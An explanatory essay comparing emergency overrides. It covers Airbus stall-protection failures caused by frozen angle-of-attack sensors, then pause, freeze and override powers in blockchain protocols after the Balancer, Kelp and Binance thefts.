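Diagnosis took almost all of the 55 minutes, and the crew had that time only because the commander had already stopped the descent. His full pull on the stick probably did more to protect the passengers than switching off ADR 2 did. The sensors stayed frozen for about an hour and a half, until the descent towards Munich, so without the switch he would have had to hold the stick back for roughly another half hour. But he was already using two thirds of its travel, and a further rise in Mach number would have required more. Switching off ADR 2 removed that danger.

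### A procedure that needs less diagnosis

Airbus sent airlines a procedure on 8 December 2014, and the next day EASA (2014), the European aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive making it compulsory. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), the American version, repeats EASA's warning that in the worst case even holding the stick fully back cannot stop the nose from dropping.

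Under the procedure, if the nose keeps going down at a speed above the lowest the crew may select, and pulling back does not stop it, the crew must immediately keep one ADR on and turn off the other two. They must do the same before the nose drops if either of two warning signs appears on the speed display. One is a red Alpha Max strip that completely hides the Alpha Prot strip in steady, level flight. The other is an Alpha Prot strip that jumps by more than 30 knots during a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted.

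The procedure does not specify which two units to turn off. This makes it much faster than what the crew of flight 1829 went through, because pilots only need to recognise that the protection is acting wrongly and can work out later which sensors have failed. But the remaining unit may be one with a frozen sensor, so the directive warns that the displayed stall warning speed may be wrong afterwards. The FAA estimated that revising the manual would take one hour of work and cost $85 for each of 953 American aircraft.

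Airbus had issued very similar instructions before. A post on a pilots' forum, *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (pacinolove, 2012), reproduces a procedure that also kept one ADR on and turned two off. It followed an incident in which all the angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus had frozen during a climb. According to the US Department of Transportation, airlines could stop using the corresponding emergency procedure once they had replaced the sensors' conical mounting plates with flat ones. This may be why the Lufthansa crew found nothing suitable in their handbook, although the BFU does not discuss it. If so, the handbook no longer had instructions for frozen sensors in general because one cause of freezing had been fixed.

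A later rule required airlines to replace certain sensors, and another US rule required new flight control software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several at once. According to a plausible but unconfirmed account in a reply to Rocket3837 (2023) on the same pilots' forum, the software checks each sensor's angle against the load factor, the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight. In that account, if two sensors give implausible values, the software rejects both and the aircraft goes into alternate law. This would be an improvement on comparing the sensors with one another, because ice on a vane does not affect the load measurement.

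EASA (2019) then required airlines to remove the emergency procedure from the manuals of aircraft they had modified. One reason to remove it is that a crew that uses it by mistake gives up working stall protection. But removing it also assumes that engineers have now thought of every way two sensors can fail together, which the experience with the conical plates gives reason to doubt.

### The opposite error: Perpignan, 2008

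Sensors 1 and 2 had also frozen six years earlier on an Airbus A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA's *Information Sheet I* outlines the flight on 27 November 2008. Both sensors stopped moving at 32,000 feet and remained stuck for the rest of the flight. The crew later checked the stall protection, lost control, and crashed into the sea off the French coast near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board.

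According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, workers had rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water three days before the flight, probably without masking the sensors properly. Water got inside and froze during the flight, fixing the two vanes at 4.2° and 3.7°, ordinary values for cruising.

In the check, pilots slow the aircraft until the protection intervenes. Airbus's manual required an altitude of at least 10,000 feet, but the crew started at about 4,000 feet, roughly the height that flight 1829 later lost. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the protection, but it did not activate. It would also have stopped the automatic trim, which instead kept moving until it was fully nose-up. At 99 knots the third sensor, which still worked, set off the stall warning.

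The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its speed readings diverged. The system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to direct law, in which the pilots have to trim by hand. The displays showed a message to use manual trim, but the captain did not trim. Thrust and trim together forced the nose up more strongly than the stick could push it down. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

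Nearly identical readings thus caused a false intervention in 2014 and a missed one in 2008. At high Mach numbers, the limits fall below a frozen cruising value, and the protection acts without cause. At low speed, the true angle rises towards the stall while the frozen value stays the same, so the protection does not act. Being able to overrule the protection would have helped the pilots of flight 1829, but at Perpignan it never intervened. The fallback mode helped the Lufthansa crew, who had time and height and knew it was coming, but it gave the XL Airways captain an extra task in the middle of a stall.

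### Should pilots be able to overrule the protection?

The best argument for a firm limit is that pilots under stress sometimes raise the nose when they should lower it. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight controls rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and switched to a control law with fewer protections. The pilot flying then made what the BEA called "a sharp nose-up input", and all 228 people on board died. Normal law is designed to keep such an input from stalling the aircraft. A limit that pilots could override by pulling hard enough would do little to prevent this. But flight 447 had lost the full protection because its instruments had failed, so making the protection harder to override would not have saved the aircraft.

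The argument against rests on flights where the sensors are wrong and the aircraft is low. In July 2024 a Sukhoi Superjet crashed near Moscow after maintenance, killing its crew of three. Workers had mixed up the covers of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*. Both primary air data systems then gave readings that were far too high, and the protection activated. According to preliminary findings quoted in www1.ru's *Technical malfunctions* (2024), the aircraft had climbed to only 4,750 feet when it entered its last descent, and pulling the stick fully back did not stop the descent. Like Lufthansa's handbook ten years earlier, the crew's checklist did not cover the situation.

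Accidents alone cannot settle how strict the limit should be, because a stall that the protection prevents may leave only a few seconds of flight data, while a false activation can cause a crash. The BFU had begun to gather airlines' figures on how often sensors freeze, but the methods behind the figures differed and the bureau did not fully know them.

The ADR switches are a reasonable compromise because a frightened pilot cannot remove the protection just by pulling on the stick, but a crew that understands the fault can remove it deliberately. This works only if the crew recognises the fault in time. FlightGlobal's *Wrongly-maintained Superjet’s behaviour misled crew before overspeed and fatal dive* reports that Russian investigators believe the Superjet's crew thought they had a problem with their airspeed readings. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off.

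## Pausing smart contracts: the Balancer theft of November 2025

On 3 November 2025, attackers took about $100 million from Balancer, a set of smart contracts through which people exchange tokens without a broker. The validators of the blockchains it ran on correctly executed Balancer's program, but the program contained an arithmetic error, so they all agreed on the same wrong balances. As with the two frozen sensors on flight 1829, the vote could not expose an error that the voters shared. Stopping the theft required someone with the power to halt part of the system, and at least six groups used such a power within seven weeks. Their attempts differed widely in speed and scope, so the theft offers a rare chance to compare several kinds of stop against one attack.

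### How a pause works

Nobody can shut down a smart contract from outside, so its designers have to build in any means of stopping it. The usual means is a flag, a stored value that is either on or off. Every sensitive function first checks the flag and, if it is on, ends without doing anything. A separate function switches the flag, and only certain addresses can use it.

Such an address may belong to one person or to a multisignature wallet (a multisig), which acts only when a set number of its holders sign. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists a group in which any three of five members can disable deposits, withdrawals or both on a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Elem and Talmon's *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a faster arrangement at the lending service Liqwid, whose core team has a kill switch that needs one signature and should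 take effect within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group of at least four signers can also pause the service. Requiring more signatures makes a stolen key less dangerous but slows down honest holders.

Whoever can pause a contract need not be able to resume it. At Compound, another lending service, a "pause guardian" can stop new loans, but only a vote of token holders can restart them. Designers can also exempt some functions from the pause flag. Compound's guardian cannot stop customers from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans.

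Some contracts also give the pause power an expiry date. In version 2 (V2) of Balancer, a pool can be paused only during a fixed pause window. After that, no one can pause it, including Balancer. If a pause is still active when the window closes, it lifts automatically after a further buffer period.

A pause is a transaction that validators must add to the ledger like any other. A theft that fits into one transaction is over before anyone can react, so a pause can protect only the money the thief has not yet taken.

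### A rounding error

The pools that failed, called Composable Stable Pools, hold tokens of nearly equal value, such as different tokens backed by ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they have to round. According to ForkLog, Balancer's code rounded down in certain trades where the customer specifies the amount to receive.

Suppose the contract multiplies the requested amount by 1.05 to adjust for a difference in value. A request for 17 million units then counts as exactly 17,850,000. A request for 17 units should count as 17.85 but is rounded down to 17, so the customer pays almost 5% too little. Normally such an error is worth far less than the cost of the transaction. But Balancer let customers make a series of trades and settle at the end, and a pool's balance could fall below its safe minimum before settlement. The attackers traded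 at these tiny balances until the errors added up, then withdrew more than they had paid for.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, report that the attack began at about 7:40 UTC. It reached nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Estimates of the loss range from $94.8 million, which Elem and Talmon attribute to Balancer's post-mortem, to $128 million, which the security firm Cyvers gave in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). The estimates probably differ partly because only some include rescued money and losses at other exchanges that had copied Balancer's code.

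Analysts at first misjudged the cause. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* cited an analysis that blamed a faulty access check. Rekt's *Balancer* describes engineers at the security firm Certora searching the code to identify the type of flaw while the thefts continued. A pause required knowing only that money was leaving the pools, not which flaw was responsible.

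### Two generations of pools

The newer version 6 pools were still within their pause window. Rekt reports that the monitoring company Hypernative's emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that one minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was paused. Balancer also disabled the contract that created these pools and put the paused pools into recovery mode, which lets depositors withdraw their share by a simpler route.

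Accounts differ on whether a person ordered the pause. ForkLog reports that Hypernative's system suspended the pools automatically, while Elem and Talmon write that Balancer's team triggered the pause after Hypernative detected the attack. If ForkLog is right, the human decision came earlier, when someone chose which warning signs should trigger a pause.

Many of the version 5 pools had been running for years, and their pause windows had expired. Balancer said it had paused "any pools that could be paused" (quoted in Payment Expert, 2025). The version 5 pools took most of the damage, although Balancer's team knew about the attack and was willing to stop it.

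For these pools, the remaining defence was to take the money out before the attackers did. *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* lists about $3.9 million recovered on four blockchains by outside "white hats", hackers who return what they take. Balancer had agreed in advance to pay rescuers 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per rescue, if they identified themselves. The rescuers on Arbitrum gave up their reward by staying anonymous.

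Certora removed another $4.1 million on Balancer's behalf from version 5 pools that the attackers had not yet touched. It seems to have done this about nine days after the first theft. The blocks that Xeonus and 0xDanko use to work out who owned the money are about 67,000 apart on Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds. By then, OpenZeppelin had published its technical analysis of the attack, so millions of dollars had stayed in pools that had a publicly known flaw and that nobody could pause.

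### Stops outside Balancer

Other organisations had powers of their own over the stolen tokens or over the blockchains where the thieves held them.

Sonic's intervention was the most precise. Within two hours, Sonic Labs, the developer of the Sonic blockchain, froze the accounts it suspected. The freeze prevented those accounts from transferring tokens directly, but many tokens also let an owner sign a permission that someone else can submit. The attacker signed such permissions and moved the tokens through an address that Sonic had not frozen. Elem and Talmon put the loss at 78.5% of the funds. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that Sonic first froze $3.3 million, and that the attacker got around the freeze and converted the money to ether.

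Berachain's response was the broadest. Its exchange used a copy of Balancer's code and lost about $12 million. The validators stopped the whole chain roughly two hours after the attack began, according to Rekt. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* explains that the repair was more complicated than an ordinary software change because the theft involved tokens other than Berachain's own. The foundation kept the chain halted while developers worked on it. According to AMBCrypto, Berachain had recovered $12.8 million and begun to repay users by the time Balancer published its first report on 5 November.

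It is unclear how much of that money the halt saved. A bot operator had intercepted the funds, described himself as a white hat and offered to sign transactions returning them. If he was sincere, the halt saved little. But Berachain's validators could not be sure he was, and the halt meant they did not have to rely on his promise. They also blacklisted his wallet so that it could send money only to the foundation's recovery address.

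The first halt on Gnosis Chain was at its bridge to Ethereum. According to Gnosis Chain's *Governance Decisions*, a board of bridge governors stopped 20 tokens from moving to Ethereum on the day of the theft, which required 8 of its 16 members to agree. This trapped the thief's tokens on Gnosis Chain along with everyone else's. Meanwhile, the validators prepared a soft fork, which tightens the rules so that validators reject transactions they would previously have accepted. Once it was in place, on 7 November, the board reopened the bridge.

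Closing the bridge also caused problems for people who had nothing to do with Balancer. Chaos Labs, a risk adviser to the lending service Aave, pointed out that traders normally keep a token's price on Gnosis Chain close to its price on Ethereum by buying it where it is cheaper and moving it to the other chain to sell. With the bridge closed, the prices could drift apart, and Aave might be unable to sell a defaulting borrower's collateral for enough to cover the loan. About $33.5 million of collateral was exposed, so Chaos Labs recommended effectively halting most new deposits and loans on Gnosis Chain by cutting their limits to a single token.

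StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens, used an override instead of a halt. Late on 3 November, the seven members of its emergency multisig gave their wallet the right to create and destroy those tokens. They destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet, created the same number in their own, and then revoked the right (DL News, *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds*). According to crypto.news (2025), they recovered 5,041 of the 6,851 osETH taken, about 74%. The thief had already exchanged the rest for ether, which StakeWise did not control.

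The soft fork on Gnosis Chain had frozen $9.4 million but could not return it. Returning the money required a hard fork, a change of rules that every participating computer must adopt to stay on the same chain. In The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*, one supporter argued that "choosing not to act is not neutrality", while another participant wanted strict rules for such interventions first. The fork went ahead on 22 December, 49 days after the theft, though Elem and Talmon put the delay at about 30 days. The announcement quoted by crypto.news said the money was out of the hacker's control.

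| Who acted | After how long | Scope | What the action saved | Who else it affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer, with Hypernative | About 20 minutes from the first alert | Version 6 pools | Most of the money in those pools | Other users of the paused pools | Rekt, ForkLog |
| Sonic Labs | Within 2 hours | Suspected accounts | Little, since the thief got around the freeze | Apparently nobody | Elem and Talmon, CertiK |
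| Berachain's validators | About 2 hours | The whole blockchain | $12.8 million, though the holder had offered to return it | Every user of the chain | Rekt, AMBCrypto |
| Gnosis bridge board | The same day, for 4 days | 20 tokens leaving the chain | $9.4 million, together with the soft fork | Anyone moving those tokens, and users of Aave | Gnosis Chain, The Defiant |
| StakeWise's multisig | Late the same day | Two tokens in the thief's wallets | About $20.7 million | No other holders directly | DL News, crypto.news |
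| Gnosis Chain's validators | 49 days | The rules of the whole chain | Return of the same $9.4 million | Operators, who had to update or face penalties | The Defiant, crypto.news |

Of these six, only Balancer's pause prevented money from being taken out of its pools. The other five depended on the thief being slow to move the proceeds. StakeWise recovered the most, many hours later, because most of its tokens were still in the wallets the thief had first used. If the thief had sold them by midday, the same seven people with the same powers would have recovered nothing.

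A narrow stop is preferable when it works, because it doesn't affect other users. But Sonic's freeze had to cover every route by which money could leave an account, and it missed one. Gnosis Chain's governors needed a less precise understanding of the thief's options, because they closed the bridge to everyone and reopened it once the validators had a narrower measure ready. Starting with a broad halt is probably better when nobody yet understands the attack, provided the halt ends quickly. The board did much the same after another hack in June 2026, when it closed the bridge for two days.

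### A faulty reward and a seven-day wait

Compound's users had approved the update that caused its losses in 2021. Compound pays customers rewards in its own token, COMP. The update to the reward rule took effect at the end of September with a mistake that let some customers claim far more than they had earned. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said about 280,000 COMP was at risk, worth more than $80 million at the time.

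The pause guardian could stop deposits, loans, transfers and the seizure of collateral, but it had no function for stopping reward claims. Leshner acknowledged that no one could turn them off. On 3 October, a call to a public function moved about 200,000 more COMP from a reserve into the faulty contract, where customers could claim it too.

Any repair had to go through the same procedure as the faulty update. A proposal waited two days before voting began, the vote lasted three days, and an approved change then spent two more days in a timelock, a contract that holds a change for a fixed time before anyone can execute it. A repair therefore took about seven days, however quickly someone wrote it.

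A timelock is meant to give people time to find a bad change and veto it or withdraw their money, which works only if someone competent reviews the change during the wait. At Compound, nobody recognised the mistake while the update was waiting, so the bad change took effect, and the timelock then delayed the correction.

Delay can still be a good policy despite one failure. In an invented example, if one update in 100 would lose $50 million and a week of scrutiny catches half of these, a seven-day delay saves an average of $250,000 per update. If one update in 50 is an urgent repair and each day without it costs $1 million, the same delay costs an average of $140,000 per update. The delay is then worth having, but only by $110,000 per update.

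If someone could pause the faulty payments within an hour, the repair could wait a week with little further loss, and the timelock would still protect users against a bad repair. The pause needs no delay because it introduces no new code. If Compound's guardian had also been able to pause COMP payments, it could have kept the remaining COMP in the contract while voters examined the correction.

### Rejecting a transaction before it runs

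Even a quick pause comes too late for the first victim. Elem and Talmon describe a newer method, the Phylax Credible Layer, that checks transactions before they are carried out. The developers of a smart contract write assertions, which are conditions that must always hold. The sequencer, the computer that puts a network's transactions in order, simulates each transaction and drops any that would break an assertion. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, added the method to its sequencer in January 2026.

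One user is Euler, a lending service from which attackers took $197 million in March 2023. Euler had no immediate way to stop them and recovered money by negotiating. Its main assertion now is that no single transaction may make a healthy account liquidatable, meaning open to forced sale of its collateral. Because the assertion rules out this result, nobody has to predict the method of attack.

An assertion might have stopped the Balancer theft, such as one requiring that trades never reduce the value behind each depositor's share. But only a check on the whole series of trades would have been reliable, because a check on each trade has to tolerate tiny rounding differences, and the attackers profited by accumulating them. Trail of Bits recommends documenting and testing such conditions thoroughly, since the old rule that rounding should favour the pool is not enough to catch unusual cases.

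Assertions cannot prevent some harms because they can only forbid results that can be expressed in terms of data on the ledger. A thief with a stolen key can sign a valid order, and no assertion can detect from the signature alone that the wrong person is signing. In October 2024, attackers took $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital after compromising its developers' hardware wallets, the devices that held their signing keys. Likewise, if an oracle reports a false price, a condition based on that price may allow a ruinous loan. At Compound, an assertion that customers receive no more than the reward rule allows would have passed the excessive payments because the rule was wrong, though a fixed daily limit on the total would have caught them.

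Elem and Talmon say the method has no false positives by construction, but only in the sense that it rejects nothing except what an assertion forbids. A limit on withdrawals would also block honest depositors trying to escape a real crisis. The sequencer's operator controls whether the checks run, so users must trust that operator instead of the holders of a pause key. Pre-execution checks are therefore a good first defence against results that developers can define, but they do not replace a pause for results that developers cannot define.

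### Should a pause power expire?

Balancer let its pause windows close because people put money into a smart contract partly on the understanding that nobody can interfere with it afterwards. Anyone who holds a pause key still can, and an attacker might obtain that key. Gnosis Chain's log records two incidents of this kind in 2026. An attacker obtained the private key of one company that helped to run the bridge, and another company had to replace its addresses after someone compromised a developer's laptop. Neither key alone could control the bridge, but a service with a single pause key would not have had that protection.

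Temporary powers also tend to last. Elem and Talmon compare them with Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. An expiry date written into the contract prevents this, because the power ends without the holders having to give it up. After the rescue, StakeWise voluntarily proposed a vote to remove its emergency powers, writing that their first use should also be their last.

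Balancer's older pools still had the flaw after running for years, even though prominent firms had audited the protocol several times. This weakens the case for a fixed expiry date, which assumes that a contract becomes safer with age. The version 6 pools had the same flaw but fared much better, and the obvious difference was that Balancer could still pause them. Expiry did not preserve users' confidence either. AMBCrypto reports that deposits in Balancer fell from $443 million to $186 million after the attack, a drop twice as large as the highest estimate of the theft.

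Elem and Talmon suggest that a pause power should expire only after the code has passed certain tests, such as a mathematical proof of its correctness or a long bug bounty in which no one finds a critical flaw. The second test would have been little help to Balancer, whose old pools looked safe because years had passed without anyone finding such a flaw. A proof would be stronger, but only if it covered the condition that the attackers broke.

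Their other suggestion, a mandate that lapses unless users renew it, is more convincing because it forces a regular decision. It also needs a sensible default for when users don't vote. If the power to pause lapses while their money is still in the contract, they are in the same position as Balancer's depositors were. The contract could instead stop taking new deposits when a mandate runs out, and keep the pause available until existing deposits have been withdrawn.

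Designers can also make the pause power less dangerous. A thief or dishonest manager would gain little from a key that can suspend trading for two weeks but cannot block withdrawals, so there is less reason to make it expire. Withdrawals can be part of an attack, as they were at Balancer, but a recovery mode that pays each depositor a simple share avoids the complicated calculations where such errors tend to occur. Balancer's third version keeps an emergency committee with a limited mandate. For the older pools, the closing date of each pause window was fixed in advance, so Balancer could have urged depositors to move to newer pools before it passed.

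## Overruling a blockchain's record: Sui in 2025 and Arbitrum in 2026

In a halt, validators refuse to carry out a thief's transactions. The ledger stays as it is, so the thief still owns the coins and can spend them if the validators relent. In an override, which takes more agreement, validators return the coins to the victim without the thief's signature. After the Balancer theft, Gnosis Chain's validators froze the stolen money within four days but needed seven weeks to return it. The Sui blockchain had gone through the same steps six months earlier. Arbitrum used a different process in 2026, when a council of 12 took stolen money from a thief and a much larger group of voters then had to decide where it should go.

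### Sui: one third can refuse, two thirds must act

In May 2025 thieves robbed Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Sui's validators refused transactions from the thieves' addresses, which froze about $162 million. According to Elem and Talmon, the validators used a list of blocked addresses that can be changed while the software is running. BNB Chain, another blockchain, had written blocked addresses directly into its software after a $570 million theft in 2022. That method is presumably slower, because operators have to install a new version.

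Sui weights each validator's vote by its stake, the coins that the validator and its supporters have locked up as security. A transaction takes effect only if validators with more than two thirds of the stake approve it. As in any Byzantine quorum, validators with just over one third can therefore block transactions, which lets them freeze an account without changing the rules or winning a ballot. Each validator's operator adds the thief's addresses to its own list, and the freeze takes effect once operators with just over one third of the stake have done so.

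The same third of the stake cannot return the money, because a transfer to the victims also needs approval from validators with more than two thirds. Even that majority cannot make the transfer under the ordinary rules, because a correctly working validator rejects any transfer the owner has not signed. The validators must first adopt software that makes an exception for this transfer. If validators with only half the stake adopt it, the other half still reject the transfer and it never takes effect. On Sui, holders of 90.9% of the stake voted to recover the funds, and the remaining 9.1% was far below the third needed to block the recovery.

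The lower threshold for refusal makes sense, since a mistaken freeze usually does less damage than a mistaken transfer. But validators with a third of the stake could freeze anyone they dislike, not just a thief. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had active freezing functions and another 19 could add them with minor changes.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a layer 2 network, meaning that it processes transactions outside Ethereum to make them cheaper and then records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, form the Arbitrum DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), which governs the network by vote and elects the 12 members of its Security Council. In an emergency, nine members can change the network's core contracts immediately, without a vote of token holders, so any four can block such a change by not signing.

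The council also uses this power for ordinary repairs. In May 2026, a month after using it to take ether from a thief, the council fixed a flaw in a timelock that belongs to Arbitrum's own voting system. This repair moved nobody's money. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's notice, the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, raised the matter at 00:24 British time on 22 May, and the council completed the upgrade more than 66 hours later, at 18:50 on 24 May.

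### Moving ether without the owner's key

On 18 April 2026 attackers robbed Kelp, a service that issues a token called rsETH, backed by ether locked up elsewhere. Kelp's bridge between blockchains accepted a message as genuine if a single verifier confirmed it, a quorum of 1 of 1. The attackers got a false message confirmed and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million, according to the law firm Travers Smith in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026). They used these tokens as collateral to borrow ether. Some 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

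According to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, LayerZero, which supplied the bridge's technology, blamed Kelp for using only one verifier. Kelp replied that this was the default setting and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate.

Only the holder of an address's private key, the secret number that produces its signatures, can normally spend from that address. The council got around this by way of the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum. Arbitrum relies on the Inbox to identify who sent a message, so whoever controls the Inbox's code can name any sender. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) sets out the steps:

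1. The council replaced the Inbox's code with a version that had one extra function, which could send a message in the name of any address.
2. It used this function to order, in the thief's name, a transfer of the ether to a new address.
3. It put the original code back.

The three steps ran as one atomic transaction, which either completes entirely or has no effect, so nobody else could use the altered Inbox between steps. Travers Smith reports that the sequence fitted into one Ethereum block and that Arbitrum kept running.

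Arbitrum's computers followed their rules throughout. They agreed on the transfer because they had all received the same false statement about who had ordered it. The frozen sensors on flight 1829 similarly gave the flight computers false data, though by accident. The false statement could also mislead outside observers. CryptoPotato mentions a report that the thief appeared to have burned 30,766 ether, meaning sent it where nobody can retrieve it. The report was probably describing the council's transfer.

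Sui's validators could freeze money by doing nothing, but Arbitrum's council had to move it, so the council's freeze was technically an override. The council left the ether at the new address and announced that only a decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. That seems to be a promise rather than a technical barrier, because nine members could impersonate the new address as easily as the old one. Robby Greenfield made a similar point in a reply to the council's notice, writing that the council had removed the function but that its power to add such a function was not limited to recovering stolen money.

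### Two days in April, one in October

The council finished at 11:26 pm Eastern time on 20 April, between two and three days after the theft. Its notice gives the date as 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had appeared by 12:26 am that day.

The council seems to have spent most of the delay before the transfer working out whether and how to act. Griff Green, a council member, spoke of "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Law enforcement advised the council on the thief's identity. The nine votes in favour were the number required, so they do not show that the other three members objected, although Bitcoinist (2026) interprets them as a sign of how divided the members were. As in most of the Balancer rescues, there was time to act only because the thief was slow to move the money.

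The second case went faster. On 29 October 2026, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the council moved 8,425.997 ether and about 74.56 million ARB into a holding address at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, within about a day of the theft. It temporarily altered the Inbox, as it had in April. The tested method and the earlier argument about the principle probably helped.

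The thief's ARB tokens gave the council another reason to hurry, because ARB tokens carry votes. The most important proposals need at least 150 million tokens in favour, and the thief held almost half that number.

### What became of the April money

Five days after the freeze, Aave Labs, Kelp, LayerZero and two other firms proposed sending the ether, much of which the thief had borrowed from Aave, to a joint fund for holders of rsETH. The proposal passed a non-binding vote, but a group with no connection to Kelp then claimed the ether.

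On 1 May, Charlie Gerstein served a restraining notice on the Arbitrum DAO in a post in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the proposal. He represented people who had won damages against North Korea in American courts, in one case as early as 2015. According to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, his firm argued that the Kelp thieves were the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, and that the stolen ether was therefore North Korean property that could be used to pay those damages.

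Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court Imposed Restraining Order* warned that members who moved the money before a final ruling might face unlimited personal liability, and that Aave Labs' promise to cover their costs was unlikely to protect them in court. Voters had not faced this risk while the thief held the ether.

Aave LLC asked the court to cancel the notice. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) describes the compromise the court ordered on 8 May. Token holders could vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC without violating the notice. But the restraint would still apply after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not lend, sell or distribute the ether without the court's permission. The order did not decide whether the ether belonged to the victims of the theft or could go to North Korea's creditors.

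The Arbitrum Foundation recommended going ahead, and *26 May, 2026* (2026), a list of current votes on the forum, gave 28 May as the last day of the binding vote. During the vote, a delegate checked the proposed transaction and found that it would move 0.05 ether less than the amount in the proposal. Another participant in *[Constitutional] AIP* worked out that the difference was the transaction fee, which could only be paid from the frozen address. The difference was only about $100, but the waiting period had served its purpose by giving someone time to check the code against the proposal.

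Some delegates defended the compromise on principle. L2BEAT, which analyses layer 2 networks, voted in favour and denied that the case set a precedent for courts forcing the DAO to act. In its view, the DAO had chosen the most responsible option available. That is true of the vote itself, but the court had narrowed the options. The proposers had originally planned to send the ether to a wallet controlled by four organisations, any three of which could release it. Because of the court's order, they replaced this wallet with a single company under restraint.

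### A slower return for Binance

Binance's proposal included the risk of a court case from the start. On 5 November, Binance asked the DAO to return the tokens through the same temporary change to the Inbox. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reports in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) that Binance expected the process to take about 49 days, including a week of discussion, a week for a non-binding vote, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 days of waiting periods before the transfer.

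Binance's companies promised to cover, without limit, the legal costs of the foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, a company associated with Arbitrum. The proposal also bars the transfer while a court order forbids it. This soon mattered because a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction on 18 November that names the Arbitrum Foundation as a holder of stolen assets. If a court later finds that someone else is entitled to the tokens, Binance must give them up or pay their value.

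According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour by 2 December, enough to pass the threshold two days before voting was due to close. At least 18 more days of waiting would follow the close of voting, so Binance could not receive the tokens before 22 December, 53 days after the freeze.

This is slow, but a victim can usually wait once the money is out of the thief's reach. Freezing the money is also faster because it takes only nine people, who can act within a day, while a vote open to thousands of token holders decides where the money goes.

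### A freeze without a vote: Osmosis

In November 2026 the validators of Osmosis, a blockchain built around a token exchange, froze 64 accounts through a software patch. They held no governance vote and set no end date for the freeze.

Arbitrum's freezes had no end date either. If token holders had rejected the proposal in May, the ether would have stayed frozen until somebody found another way to release it. But everyone knew that a vote by token holders could release it, and a proposal to do so appeared within five days. On Osmosis, a wrongly frozen account stayed frozen if nobody acted, and its owner had no scheduled decision to wait for and no vote to try to win.

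If freezes expired automatically, this problem would be solved for innocent owners, but a thief would also regain stolen coins whenever voters did nothing. A deadline for holding a vote is probably better, because the owner would get a hearing and the coins would stay frozen until the vote was over.

### When the wrong people hold the emergency power

Beanstalk issued a token meant to keep a steady value of one dollar, and it let its users vote on changes to the project. An emergency route let a large majority pass changes faster than usual. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough voting power to form that majority alone, approved a proposal that paid him the project's funds, and repaid the loan. The software counted the votes correctly but did not check how long he had held them. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

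Projects can reduce this risk by counting only tokens that voters held before a proposal appeared. They can also limit the emergency route to pausing, which gives a thief little to gain. Beanstalk's emergency route could move money quickly, although responding to an attack required only speed.

Attackers cannot borrow seats on a council of known people as they can borrow votes, but they can deceive its members. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the Kelp theft, attackers took about $285 million in twelve minutes from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. According to Travers Smith, they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own to win trust. They eventually obtained signatures from Drift's security council that worked like a blank cheque. They used the council's powers to list a worthless token as collateral,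 remove the withdrawal limits and empty the vaults.

Emergency actions by Arbitrum's council take effect without a waiting period, as Drift's changes did. Contributors prepare each transaction, and the council checks it before nine members sign. This makes an attack much harder than if a single key were enough, but only if the members understand what they are signing. An attacker who deceived nine of them could do far more damage than one who robbed a single exchange, because the Inbox can be used to impersonate anyone.

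### The case for a record nobody can overrule

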